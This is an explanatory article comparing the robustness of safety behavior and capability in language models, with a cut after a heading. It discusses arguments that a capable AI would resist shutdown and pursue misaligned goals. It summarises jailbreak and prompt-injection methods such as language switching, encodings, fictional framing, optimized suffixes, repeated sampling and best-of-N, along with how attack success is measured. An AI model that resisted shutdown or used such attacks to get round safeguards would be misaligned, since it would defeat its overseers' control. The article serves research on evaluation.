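# Comparing the Robustness of Safety and Capability in AI Models on a Common Scale

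## The claim that safety is more fragile, and how each property is tested

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, acquire both capability and safety behavior in training. Capability is what a model is able to do, such as solve an algebra problem or fix a bug in a program. Researchers usually score it as the share of tasks a model does correctly. Safety behavior is the conduct that developers train for, such as declining to help someone make a nerve agent. A model can lose either when conditions change. Robustness is how well a behavior holds up under change. For example, a model's arithmetic is robust to typing errors if the model still answers correctly when a question contains a few of them.

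A perturbation is a change to an input that should not change the right response. Typing errors are one example, since 17 plus 25 is still 42 when somebody misspells "plus". A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used, as when a model trained mostly on English text is asked questions in Zulu. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model do what its safety training teaches it to refuse, such as a request for weapon instructions presented as a scene in a novel.

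Many people who work on AI safety think a model's capability is more robust than its safety, so that a disturbed model stays capable but stops being safe. Support for this view comes partly from a theoretical argument made in 2022 and partly from the long record of successful jailbreaks. These concern different things, but people often conflate them.

### Where the claim comes from

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that capabilities generalize further than alignment. Generalizing means continuing to work in situations unlike those in training, and alignment is the match between what a system pursues and what its makers want. Soares ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at the time, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. His colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky had made the claim shortly before, in a line quoted in the review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*: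 "Capabilities generalize further than alignment once capabilities start to generalize far."

The argument is that training corrects false beliefs but can leave wrong goals uncorrected. When a system holds a false belief, its predictions fail, and training pushes the belief toward the truth. Because the world is consistent, many unrelated training tasks push toward the same accurate and useful thinking. Soares compared this to a well that systems slide into. But this process doesn't determine which goals the thinking serves. If a system acquires a goal that agrees with its developers' wishes on every training case but departs from them elsewhere, no prediction fails, so nothing corrects the goal.

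His main illustration is human evolution. Natural selection favored apes that passed on their genes, and it did so through hunger and a sex drive, which worked well enough at the time. When their descendants became able to reason about genetic fitness, they did not adopt it as a goal, and they invented condoms. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* adds that humans caused the distribution shift themselves, by inventing options their ancestors never had, such as birth control and ice cream.

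Soares argued that alignment lags behind capability, and also that growth in capability would weaken safety training that had worked until then. In his account, a more capable system has an incentive to resist constraints such as letting people shut it down, because staying in operation helps with almost any goal.

The analogy has drawn much criticism. One commenter under the post noted that AI development resembles evolution in some ways and differs in others. Any workable approach to alignment will exploit one of the differences, the commenter argued, so the analogy alone cannot distinguish good proposals from bad ones. Beren Millidge argued the reverse of the claim in a 2024 essay, *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities*. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how much future systems will learn on their own and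 how much people will supervise them.

Soares's claim is hard to test on existing models. He expected the split once capabilities generalize well enough to master fields like physics and bioengineering, far outside the training data, and he gave no measurable threshold. He also said in advance that a language model answering moral questions as well as it answers other questions would not be much evidence either way. Similarly, a chatbot that gives in to a trick is not the event he predicted. Researchers can test a related but more modest claim by measuring whether a particular model's trained conduct breaks down under changes that leave its competence intact.

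### Jailbreaks as evidence

*Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that jailbreaks are evidence of inner misalignment, in which a system trained toward one objective ends up following another. The post considers only blatant requests, such as one for a nerve agent recipe, and excludes borderline ones. No annotator ever rewarded a model for fulfilling a blatant request, so the training signal was correct. AI companies also have strong commercial and legal reasons to fix the problem, and the models apparently recognize such requests as wrong even while they comply.

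For years, developers have patched jailbreaks and people have found new ones, many of them as simple as switching to a different language, the past tense, or an unusual encoding. A person who understood the rule against helping others do serious harm would recognize a harmful request in any of these forms. The post concludes that the models never learned the rule, only narrow substitutes for it that produce refusals on inputs like those in safety training and fail on others. It is arguing against the hope that alignment will come easily because human values appear throughout the training data.

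This compares refusal with the rule that developers intended, and reveals little about capability. The evidence on capability is the remark that the model still understands a disguised request but no longer refuses it. That observation is real, but it is a narrow basis for ranking safety against capability. The post doesn't test how the same disguises affect the model's other abilities, such as whether it can still do algebra when the problem is written in the same odd encoding.

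A footnote in the post responds to the objection that jailbreaks are merely a failure of adversarial robustness, the sort of error a neural network makes when someone searches hard enough for an input that breaks it. It says this description does not fit models that seem to know the rule and break it anyway.

One commenter pointed out that many jailbreaks use a false story in which helping would be right. A model that believes the story and helps has made a defensible moral choice based on bad information: "It's still aligned, it's just been conned." If so, the model's fault is gullibility, which is a lack of capability, because it could not tell a plausible story from a silly one. The same commenter noted that other jailbreaks get the model to play a different character, so the well-behaved assistant is no longer answering. The post's author granted that alignment may be a property of characters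 more than of models, but replied that what matters in practice is whether the whole model is safe.

It is unclear how many known jailbreaks work by deceiving the model. Another participant objected that some are near-gibberish, which cannot make a model believe anything. Both kinds exist, but nobody in the discussion knew how common each was. One participant thought that collections of jailbreaks from real use could show this.

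A stronger objection to the inference came from a commenter, who wrote in a shorter reply that inputs that defeat a system nearly always exist. A correct password defeats an encrypted file, and humans have their own weak points. Robustness depends on how much effort it takes to find such an input, and good defenses increase that effort. The existence of a jailbreak is therefore almost no evidence that safety is more fragile than capability. The effort needed to find it is much better evidence, but only when compared with the effort needed to make the model fail in some other way. If a minute of rewording defeats a refusal, and a minute of rewording also makes the same model fail at algebra, then refusal is not the weaker property. The post's list of easy tricks shows that refusal has been easy to defeat, but it omits how hard it is to defeat anything else.

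A commenter in the same thread tried to settle the matter by proof, citing a theoretical paper as showing that if a model has any chance of producing some output, a suitable prompt can make that output nearly certain. The commenter withdrew the claim after rereading the paper. Even if true, it would not have shown that safety is more fragile, because it would have applied to wrong answers as well as harmful ones. A model nearly always has some small chance of getting a sum wrong.

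### Robustness on two axes

The idea that a system can stay competent in a new situation but no longer behave well predates chatbot jailbreaks. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) described two ways a trained system can fail in an unfamiliar situation. It may break and achieve nothing, or it may competently pursue an objective its developers did not intend. Researchers usually treat robustness as a single number, the drop in performance between familiar situations and new ones, and both failures can produce the same drop. Mikulik proposed two axes, roughly capability and alignment. This means more robustness is not always better, because in an unfamiliar situation a confused system may be safer than a capable one with the wrong aim.

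Chatbots fit the picture fairly well. If a jailbroken model answers a forbidden chemistry question with nonsense, it has lost both properties; if it answers correctly, only its safety behavior has failed. (Which of these happens more often is something experimenters can measure.)

Mikulik offered the two-axis scheme as an intuition. He acknowledged that neither axis corresponded to an obvious measurable quantity, whereas the single number has a clear definition.

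A commenter suggested measuring the capability axis by first inferring the goal that best explains the system's behavior in the new situation, a technique known as inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers would then train a fresh system on that goal and count how many training steps it needs to do as well as the original. If it needs many steps, the original has kept a lot of competence.

A system pursuing one goal badly can look just like one pursuing a different goal well. A second commenter cited a paper by Armstrong and Mindermann to explain that an observer who wrongly assumes that a planner is perfect will infer a goal the planner never had. So behavior alone can't be neatly separated into a system's goals and its ability to achieve them. The commenters disagreed even about an image classifier that mislabels a picture of a panda. The mistake looks like a capability failure because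 the classifier has essentially no inner goals, but if its objective is described as "classify pandas accurately", the same mistake is a failure to keep to the objective.

The commenter who raised this difficulty did not think it fatal. People tell incompetence from ill will all the time, using information beyond the act itself, and researchers can run experiments, such as briefly retraining a model or prompting it differently to see whether a missing ability turns up. With language models, researchers can also leave goals aside and count correct answers and responses that keep to a stated policy. Both axes are then measured as a share of responses. However, researchers cannot tell from these counts whether a model has the goals its developers hoped for, which was the original worry of both Mikulik and Soares. The gullible model, which fails at safety through a lack of judgment, also still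 does not fit cleanly on either axis.

### What developers test

Developers publish most of their test results in system cards, long documents that accompany new models. A good example is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. Anthropic released their successors in November with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Some of the card's tests use prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material a model reads while it works, such as a web page or a code file, to take control of the model. The card's main tests fall into three of four possible groups.

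| Property | Examples from the card | Conditions | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Software engineering (SWE-bench Pro), expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam), computer use (OSWorld 2.0) | Ordinary tasks | Average success over the tasks |
| Safety behavior, no attack | Harmful requests in a single message | Plain requests | Share of acceptable responses |
| Safety behavior, under attack | Attempts to jailbreak the safeguards; prompt injection in coding, computer use and browsing | An adversary tries to cause a failure | How often, or how badly, the attacks succeed |
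| Capability, under attack | None among the headings of the capability chapter | | |

The chapter's multilingual benchmarks come closest to filling the empty row. They test models under a distribution shift, but nobody chose the languages to make the model fail.

The system being tested also varies. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different protections. Fable has extra filters that block dangerous requests in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos has looser ones. Anthropic chose between them based on each test's purpose. The finding that no critical jailbreak had turned up applies to Fable with its filters, whereas Anthropic ran its standard tests of harmful requests on Mythos. A robust safety score can therefore reflect both a model and its filters, and it would be odd to credit it to the model's training alone.

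OpenAI divides things in much the same way. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two days later, has a chapter called "Robustness" that covers only jailbreaks and prompt injection. In this usage, robustness has come to mean safety under attack. Developers sensibly test where they expect attackers. People who want a nerve agent recipe will work hard to get one, but few users stand to gain from making their own assistant fail at algebra.

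The two kinds of score have little to do with each other. Digital Applied (2026), a vendor's blog, reports selected results from Anthropic's June card for Claude Fable 5. The model scored 29.3% on FrontierCode Diamond, a hard programming benchmark. Adaptive attacks, which adjust to the model they face, succeeded in injecting instructions into its coding work at a rate of 0.41%, with 200 attempts per scenario. If the two scores were comparable measures of robustness, they would imply that safety is much more robust than capability.

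An earlier card, for Claude Opus 4.6, gives the opposite impression. VentureBeat reported from the February 2026 card that when the model was operating a graphical interface, a single prompt injection attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts succeeded against the same model. Its resistance to this class of attack therefore varied widely with the setting and the number of attempts.

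The 29.3% is the share of hard problems the model solves without interference, so it is a baseline rather than a measure of robustness. Robustness would be the share of those solved problems that the model still solved under attack. To measure it, testers could give an attacker 200 tries at each solved problem to reword the task or plant a misleading comment without changing the correct solution. A problem would count as lost if any try led the model to a wrong solution. Safety tests already work roughly this way. If the model still solved most of these problems, but most of its refusals and resistance to injection failed, a fair test would support the belief that safety is more fragile. If both fell at about the same rate, much of the gap would come from differences in how the two are tested.

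## Averages, worst cases and repeated attempts

A language model can respond differently each time it receives the same message, because its output is normally partly random. It may refuse a harmful request nine times and fulfill it the tenth, or solve an equation nine times and then get it wrong. Testers therefore have to decide how many responses to collect for each item and how to combine them into one score. Capability tests and safety tests often differ in these choices, and that difference alone can make safety look much less robust than capability.

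### Ways of counting

The one-attempt rate is the chance, p, that an outcome occurs on a single try. The k-attempt rate is the chance that it occurs at least once in k tries. If the tries are independent and p stays constant, the chance that the outcome never occurs is (1 − p)^k, so the k-attempt rate is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an attack that works 1% of the time. In 90 tries, it has about a 60% chance of working at least once.

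People who test capability use two scores based on repeated tries. Pass@k ("pass at k") is the chance that at least one of k tries succeeds, and pass^k ("pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Suppose a model solves a problem in 8 of 10 runs. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 44 contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 98%. Only 28 pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%.

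In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^k to test customer service agents, which have to be right with every customer. They considered pass@k suitable for tasks like programming, where an automatic check can pick out an attempt that works. Their agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, completed about 61% of retail tasks on a single try, but only about 25% on all eight tries.

Without such a check, pass@k can greatly overstate a model's ability. Brooker (2026), in *Pass@k is Mostly Bunk*, points out that a 20-sided die, which lands on any given number 5% of the time, has a pass@100 of 99.4%. The choice of score matters even with few tries. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-stage analytical work, the model GLM-5.3-Flash got 54% of one group of tasks right at least once in three tries, and 31% right all three times.

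Safety testers usually report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests on which an attack works. Many count an attack as working if any of k tries produces a harmful answer. This is the same formula as pass@k, and *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) applies it to both problem solving and jailbreaking. But extra tries raise a model's capability score and lower its safety score, because a success in a safety test is the attacker's. A k-attempt ASR should therefore be compared with the chance of at least one wrong answer in k tries, which is 1 − pass^k. For the GPT-4o agent, this was about 39% on one try and 75% over eight.

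Suppose a model gets 5% of algebra answers wrong and fulfills 5% of harmful requests, with the same 5% chance on every question and every request. The two behaviors are equally reliable. Over 50 tries at each item, the chance of at least one wrong algebra answer is 92%, and so is the chance of at least one fulfilled harmful request, which is the model's ASR. But its pass@50 in algebra, the chance of at least one correct answer, is practically 100%, so comparing pass@50 with ASR would make the model's algebra look much more reliable than its refusals.

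The 92% figure depends on every item having the same failure rate. If a tenth of the items fail half the time and the rest never fail, the one-attempt rate is still 5%, but the 50-attempt rate is only about 10%, because almost all of that tenth will have failed at least once.

| What the behavior must do | Score for correct answers | Score for refusals | Every item fails 5% of the time | A tenth of items fail half the time |
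|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold on one try | pass@1 | 1 − one-attempt ASR | 95% | 95% |
| Hold on all 50 tries | pass^50 | 1 − 50-attempt ASR | 8% | 90% |
| Hold on at least one of 50 tries | pass@50 | No common name | about 100% | about 100% |

A comparison along any row is fair. A comparison of pass@50 with a 50-attempt ASR mixes the bottom row with the middle one.

The two right-hand columns matter in practice because real failure rates vary widely from item to item. GPT-4o passed all eight tries on 25% of the retail tasks, but it would have done so on only 2% if it had the same 61% chance on every task. The prompt injection results for Claude Opus 4.6 without safeguards are similar. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, attackers would have needed only eight attempts to reach the success rate they had after 200, so some of the test scenarios must have been far harder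 to break than others.

### What an attack success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of a quantity beyond the test itself, which statisticians call the estimand. The term ASR can refer to an estimate of either the chance that a model gives a harmful answer to a typical harmful request when asked once, or the chance that it does so at least once when asked 50 times.

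They set two conditions for a meaningful comparison. The estimands must be worth comparing, which they call conceptual coherence, and each score must measure its estimand well. The second condition can fail if, for example, the judge makes more mistakes on one model than on another. They illustrate conceptual coherence with a clinical trial. Nobody would accept a comparison of two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one, and enrolling more patients would not help.

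Chouldechova and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in a well-known 2023 paper by Huang and colleagues. Huang and colleagues reported that their method, Generation Exploitation, succeeded on 89% of harmful requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B, while a rival method, GCG, succeeded on 31%. GCG adds a computer-optimized string of characters to a request, and the experimenters took one response to each modified request. Generation Exploitation leaves the request unchanged and varies the settings that control how randomly the model picks its words. The experimenters tried 49 settings with 8 responses each, and a scoring program chose the most promising of the 392 responses. The paper therefore compared the best of 392 attempts with a single attempt. If each attempt had just a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer, 392 attempts would produce at least one 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues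 suggest that it would have been fairer to give GCG 392 attempts too, using strings that it produced along the way.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran their own experiment to see whether the settings mattered. They gave two Llama 2 models 100 harmful requests and collected 49 responses to each at every setting. The one-attempt ASR stayed around 0.2 except at the most random settings, but the best-of-49 ASR climbed as randomness increased. More randomness lowered the chance of a harmful answer for many requests, but it raised the chance for others from practically zero to slightly above zero, which is often enough to produce a harmful answer in 49 tries. Someone who saw only the best-of-49 scores would think the models had become much less safe, even though their average behavior had barely changed.

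The same problem affects claims about jailbreaks. Another team had compared 17 jailbreak methods, giving each about 50 tries per request but making the plain request only once as a baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues gave the plain requests 50 tries too, with highly random sampling. On Llama 2 7B, one of the safest models in that comparison, plain repetition reached an attack success rate (ASR) of 0.83. The best of the 17 jailbreaks had scored 0.88, and most of the others less than 0.6. The two experiments used different judges, so their scores are only roughly comparable. Many of the requests were also mild (one asked for tips on using adult dating apps), and asking once already gave an ASR of 0.31. Even so, a good part of the success credited to the jailbreaks may have come from asking 50 times.

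Nguyen and colleagues got a similar result with more plainly harmful requests and an ordinary level of randomness. In their main test, Llama 2 7B gave no harmful answers when tried once on each of 50 unaltered requests. When they repeated each request 100 times, a judge based on another language model found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. An informal check by hand found 42%. They suggest that safety training may produce "probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" of harmful behavior.

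That description is reasonable, but it fits correct answers equally well. Training has also made GPT-4o's mistakes in retail tasks less likely without ruling them out, as its drop from 61% to 25% shows. To learn whether refusal is different, the experimenters would have needed to ask Llama 2 each of 50 easy questions a hundred times and count how many questions it got wrong at least once.

The rule for counting successes can reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, Nguyen and colleagues first found that an attack based on rewriting requests beat one based on nested fictional scenes by 64% to 32%. When they allowed each attack at most five responses per request, the fictional scenes won by 66% to 16%. This change also left the rewriting attack with fewer starting points, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar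 and Tapwal, 2026) tested one attack with three templates on Mistral-7B. The best template succeeded on 69% of requests, but at least one of the three succeeded on 88%. If the counting rule matters this much when comparing two attacks on the same model, it can matter as much when comparing a refusal score with an algebra score.

### Why repeated tries follow a power law

A striking similarity between capability and safety appears when researchers plot success against the number of tries. One team had recorded how often the Pythia models, a family of small research models, solved 128 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH. Another had tried to jailbreak leading models with 159 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. In both cases, the average success rate over k tries approximately followed

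−log(average success rate) ≈ a·k^(−b),

where a and b are constants that depend on the model and the test. When the success rate is close to 1, the left side is roughly the share of items on which no try has yet succeeded. This is a power law. If b is 1/2, for example, cutting the remaining share to a tenth takes a hundred times as many tries.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the power law should be surprising. If each attempt at an item succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which shrinks exponentially, much faster than a power law. They checked the records item by item and found exponential shrinkage on each, with the power law appearing only in the average.

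They attribute the power law to how p, an item's chance of success on each try, varies across items. If every item has a 50% chance, only 0.2% of items remain without a success after nine tries. If the chances are instead spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 50%, but a tenth of the items remain without a success after nine tries and a hundredth after 99. Items with a high p usually succeed within a few tries, so the items still without a success after k tries are mostly those with p below about 1/k. If the share of such items shrinks as a power of k, so does the average failure rate. Schaeffer and colleagues proved that, under mild assumptions, the power law appears exactly when the density of items near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1).

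Llama 3 8B is an exception that fits the explanation. Attacks on it succeeded for every HarmBench request within the allowed number of tries, so it had no group of nearly unbreakable requests, and its attack success rate rose faster than a power law.

The two curves describe opposite ends of robustness, so the shared law does not show that safety and capability are equally robust. The mathematics curve tracks weak models as they eventually find answers they usually miss, while the jailbreak curve tracks models as they eventually lose refusals that usually hold. At large k, the mathematics curve depends mostly on the hardest problems, where the model has almost no capability to lose, and the jailbreak curve depends mostly on the requests the model refuses most dependably.

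A true counterpart to the jailbreak curve would plot the chance of at least one wrong answer as k grows, on problems that a model nearly always solves. This would require a stronger model and easier problems than those in the Pythia records, where the models fail most problems on the first try. Schaeffer and colleagues also suspect that the law partly reflects how people build benchmarks, because designers deliberately include a range of difficulty. If so, the similarity may be due more to the design of the tests than to the models.

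The spread of p also explains why the ranking of attacks can change with more attempts. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. An attack that makes small random changes to the text of a request did worse on one attempt than ADV-LLM, a more elaborate method, but overtook it by 15 attempts. An attack can lead on one attempt because it works very well on some requests, but gain little from repetition because it has almost no chance on the others. Feng and colleagues fitted a curve to the spread of success rates over 100 attempts and used it to predict the ASR at 1,000 attempts, with an average error of about 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method.

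All of these calculations assume that each try is independent and has the same chance of success. As Kazdan and colleagues acknowledge, this excludes attackers who learn from each refusal and models that correct their own work after an error message. The formula may well underestimate the risk from a determined attacker.

### Judging risk and explaining models

Counting worst cases is still a valid way to measure safety. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a model can behave safely throughout a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If it does so once in a million requests, a trial of 10,000 would most likely find no failures, but a billion requests would produce about a thousand. If a single working recipe for a nerve agent could kill many people, the developer needs to know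 the chance that anyone ever gets one, which an average refusal rate, even one of 99.9%, doesn't measure.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety out of its overall reliability score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would look fine in an average. The paper borrows this approach from older engineering fields. The US aviation regulator, for instance, aims for no more than one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

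But the aviation example also shows that the argument depends on how much harm a failure does, whether the failure is one of safety or capability. Aircraft software can cause a crash by miscalculating, which is a failure of capability. A model that calculates drug doses needs the same strict standard, so pass^k is the right score for its capability. If the worst result of a failed refusal is a rude poem, the average is probably good enough.

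Strict counting makes capability look less solid too. Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall reliability score covers consistent results, tolerance of changed conditions and well-judged confidence. The findings show that a high average can hide a lot of inconsistency in ordinary work. The study did not test deliberate attacks, so it does not show how capability and safety compare under attack.

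Such inconsistency often goes unrecorded. According to *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026), many studies of AI agents report only pass@1, often from a single run. Terminology can also hide it. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) treats the one-attempt success rate as a measure of capability, and success on every run as a measure of reliability. The distinction is useful, but it makes comparisons between capability and safety uneven. If an agent completes a task on one run and fails it on the next, the lapse is classed as a reliability problem rather than a capability problem, whereas a model that refuses a request on one run and complies on the next is still considered to have a safety problem.

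Whether safety training generalizes less well than capability is a question about the model, so both should be scored by the same rule. The number of tries in a safety test usually reflects the persistence of attackers, who may try thousands of times if each attempt takes little effort. Any estimate of risk should include that persistence, but it comes from people's motives and would remain even if the model refused harmful requests as reliably as it did algebra.

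Measuring one attempt is a reasonable start, but it misses rare failures. Plotting both properties over many values of k, the number of attempts, would be better, since two curves can cross, as Feng and colleagues found with attacks. *SEATauBench* (2026), which tests customer service agents in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k, the rate of success on all k attempts, by pass@1, the rate of success on a single attempt. This simple measure would work for either property. For refusals, it would be the share of requests refused on all k attempts divided by the share refused on one.

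By this measure, the GPT-4o agent kept about 41% of its retail success over eight attempts, and Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 26% of its resistance to prompt injection over 200. These figures don't show whether capability or safety is more robust, because they come from different models, 200 attempts give far more chances to fail than eight, and nobody was trying to make the retail agent fail.

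## Matching tasks, graders and starting levels

Even if testers try every algebra question and every harmful request the same number of times, the two scores may not be comparable. A program can check an algebra answer against a key, but a person or another model has to decide whether a response is harmful. The model may start out more reliable at one task than the other, or have had far more training in it. The attacker's goal may also be harder to reach in one case. Any of these differences can create an apparent gap in robustness or hide a real one.

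### Answer keys and judges

Safety testers call whoever or whatever decides whether an attack worked the judge, and it is often a language model. Its true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful responses that it marks as harmful. Its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless responses that it marks as harmful by mistake. If α is the true chance that an attack succeeds, then, as Chouldechova and colleagues show, the attack success rate that testers should expect to measure is

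E(ASR) = TPR·α + FPR·(1 − α).

An answer key without errors has a TPR of 1 and an FPR of 0, so the measured rate equals α. With a fallible judge, two equally safe systems can get different scores. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each give harmful responses half the time, and the judge classifies about 80% of each system's responses correctly. The expected ASR is 0.60 for the first system and 0.46 for the second. It follows that the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones. For the second system, these rates are 76% and 16%.

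The choice of judge can reverse a ranking. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that, according to a rule-based judge, succeeded on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT put the rates at 64% for Haiku and 36% for Sonnet. Judges differ this much because some miss most harmful responses. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) found that a classifier built for this task caught 97% of harmful responses, while three general chat models caught between 6% and 65%.

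Attacks make judging harder because they often produce strange text. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labeled 6,642 responses that four models gave under attack, and four published judges did little better than chance at matching the labels. The sample contains only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. It leaves out the plain refusals that any judge would get right, so the result understates how well judges do across all responses. But an ASR counts flagged responses as successes, and the human labelers considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest ASR fell to last place when each ASR was multiplied by the share of flagged responses that were really harmful.

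That attack was best-of-N, which tries many random variations of a request. Each try gives the judge another chance to flag a harmless response by mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, a model that never says anything harmful will have an ASR of about 63% over 100 tries. Algebra graded with an answer key doesn't have this problem, so a k-attempt ASR can look much worse than a k-attempt error rate in algebra purely because of the judge.

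If testers know the judge's error rates, they can solve the equation for α:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

The formula comes from medical screening, where it turns the share of people who test positive into an estimate of how many are ill. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for tests graded by language models, with the error rates estimated from a sample of human-labeled responses. It gives the correct 0.5 for both systems in the example. Multiplying the flag rate by the share of flags that are correct, as in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, removes false alarms but doesn't add back the harmful responses the judge missed.

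The denominator, TPR − FPR, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Fiedler (2026) notes in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* that the variance of the corrected score grows as 1/J², so a poor judge leaves a very uncertain estimate. Testers make a worse error when they measure a judge's error rates on one model and use them to correct another model's scores. Fiedler demonstrated this with MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of knowledge and reasoning whose correct answers are known. On the biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and the correction with shared error rates put it 33 points behind. A different correction, which used labeled answers from each model, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

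Fiedler's example shows that grading errors affect capability tests as well as safety tests. It also suggests that testers shouldn't assume a judge makes the same errors on refusals as on algebra, or on attacked responses as on ordinary ones, so they would need a labeled sample of each.

Even perfect grading would not help if the questions were wrong. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests that the test of 17 jailbreak methods had included as violations of OpenAI's policy on political activities. They concluded that answering one would clearly break the policy, answering two would not, and the other seven were borderline. Several requests only asked whether the model could do something, such as help create a chatbot for political advocacy. The ASR originally reported for this category was above 0.80 for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model that followed the policy exactly could look very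 unsafe on such a test.

### Units of loss

Suppose the same disturbance lowers a model's algebra accuracy from 90% to 80% and its refusal rate from 99% to 95%. Which behavior is more robust depends on the unit used to measure the change.

| Unit | Capability, 90% to 80% | Refusal, 99% to 95% | Question it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points lost | 10 | 4 | How many more failures will there be in a hundred uses? |
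| Share of the starting score lost | 11% | 4% | How much of the original performance is left? |
| Failure ratio | 2 times as many | 5 times as many | How much more common have failures become? |
| Fall in log-odds | 0.81 | 1.65 | How big was the change, given the starting level? |

The log-odds of a success rate p are ln(p / (1 − p)), the natural logarithm of successes divided by failures. This scale stretches out the region near 100%, where a score has little room to rise. A fall of 0.81 in log-odds lowers a 90% success rate to 80%, but it lowers a 99% rate only to 97.8%. Refusal in the example fell further, to 95%, so by this measure the disturbance affected it more. This reasoning assumes that a disturbance lowers the log-odds of every behavior by a similar amount, whatever its starting level. That is often a decent approximation, but it isn't guaranteed to hold.

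A company estimating how many extra complaints it will get should look at percentage points. If a single failure could be disastrous, the fivefold increase matters more. Log-odds are the best of the four measures for comparing how firmly training has established each behavior, because they partly adjust for each behavior's starting level.

Real capability results can change order in the same way. *AgentPerturb* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on two sets of office and software tasks, with and without flaws in the information they received. The average score fell from 70.3 to 55.0 on the first set and from 25.0 to 18.4 on the second. The first set lost more points (15.3 against 6.6), but the second lost a larger share of its starting score (26.4% against 21.8%). Xu and colleagues prefer the share, because a model with a low starting score has few points to lose and can look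 robust for that reason alone. On the log-odds scale, however, the first set again shows the larger drop.

Scores also have different floors. Guessing on four-option questions gets 25% on average, so a model that falls from 85% to 55% loses half of its margin over guessing. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, accounts for different floors by rescaling each raw score R to 100·(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min), where R_min and R_max are fixed reference scores for the task. For four-option questions, R_min would be 25%. On refusal tests, a broken model can get the top score instead of the lowest. A model so damaged that it outputs gibberish would get no algebra right, but it would get a perfect safety score on a test that counts only harmful answers.

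All these units compare averages, which can hide a lot of change. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an edit that swaps easily confused words in science questions. On each model tested, about fifty answers changed but accuracy hardly did, because the edit fixed nearly as many answers as it broke. The conditional flip rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, and the recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right. If a is the starting accuracy, f the flip rate and r the recovery rate, the accuracy afterwards is a(1 − f) + (1 − a)r.

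In the algebra example, the flip rate could be from 11%, if no wrong answer recovered, to 22%, if all of them did. For refusals the range is only 4% to 5%, because so few responses were wrong at the start. Capability therefore has the higher flip rate however many wrong answers recovered, even though refusal had the larger proportional increase in failures.

Recovery is usually less common than breakage, but it isn't negligible. When users disputed their answers, the two models in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) switched from a right answer to a wrong one 42% and 43% of the time, and from a wrong answer to the right one 12.5% and 14% of the time. Some researchers use "flip rate" for any change of answer, including from one wrong answer to another. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026)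 found that two models each changed about 19.5% of their answers, but one lost 6 points of accuracy and the other 8.

Two behaviors can start at the same rate and still differ in how close they are to failing. *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions* (2026), a test of six models on altered French questions, found that right answers mostly flipped where the model had only narrowly preferred them to the runner-up. A 99% refusal rate could likewise consist of firm refusals or narrow ones. Randomness can also produce false flips. If a model gets a question right half the time and testers count it as "right before" after one correct try, its answer will appear to flip half the time even if the question is unchanged.

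### Comparing a loss with the expected loss

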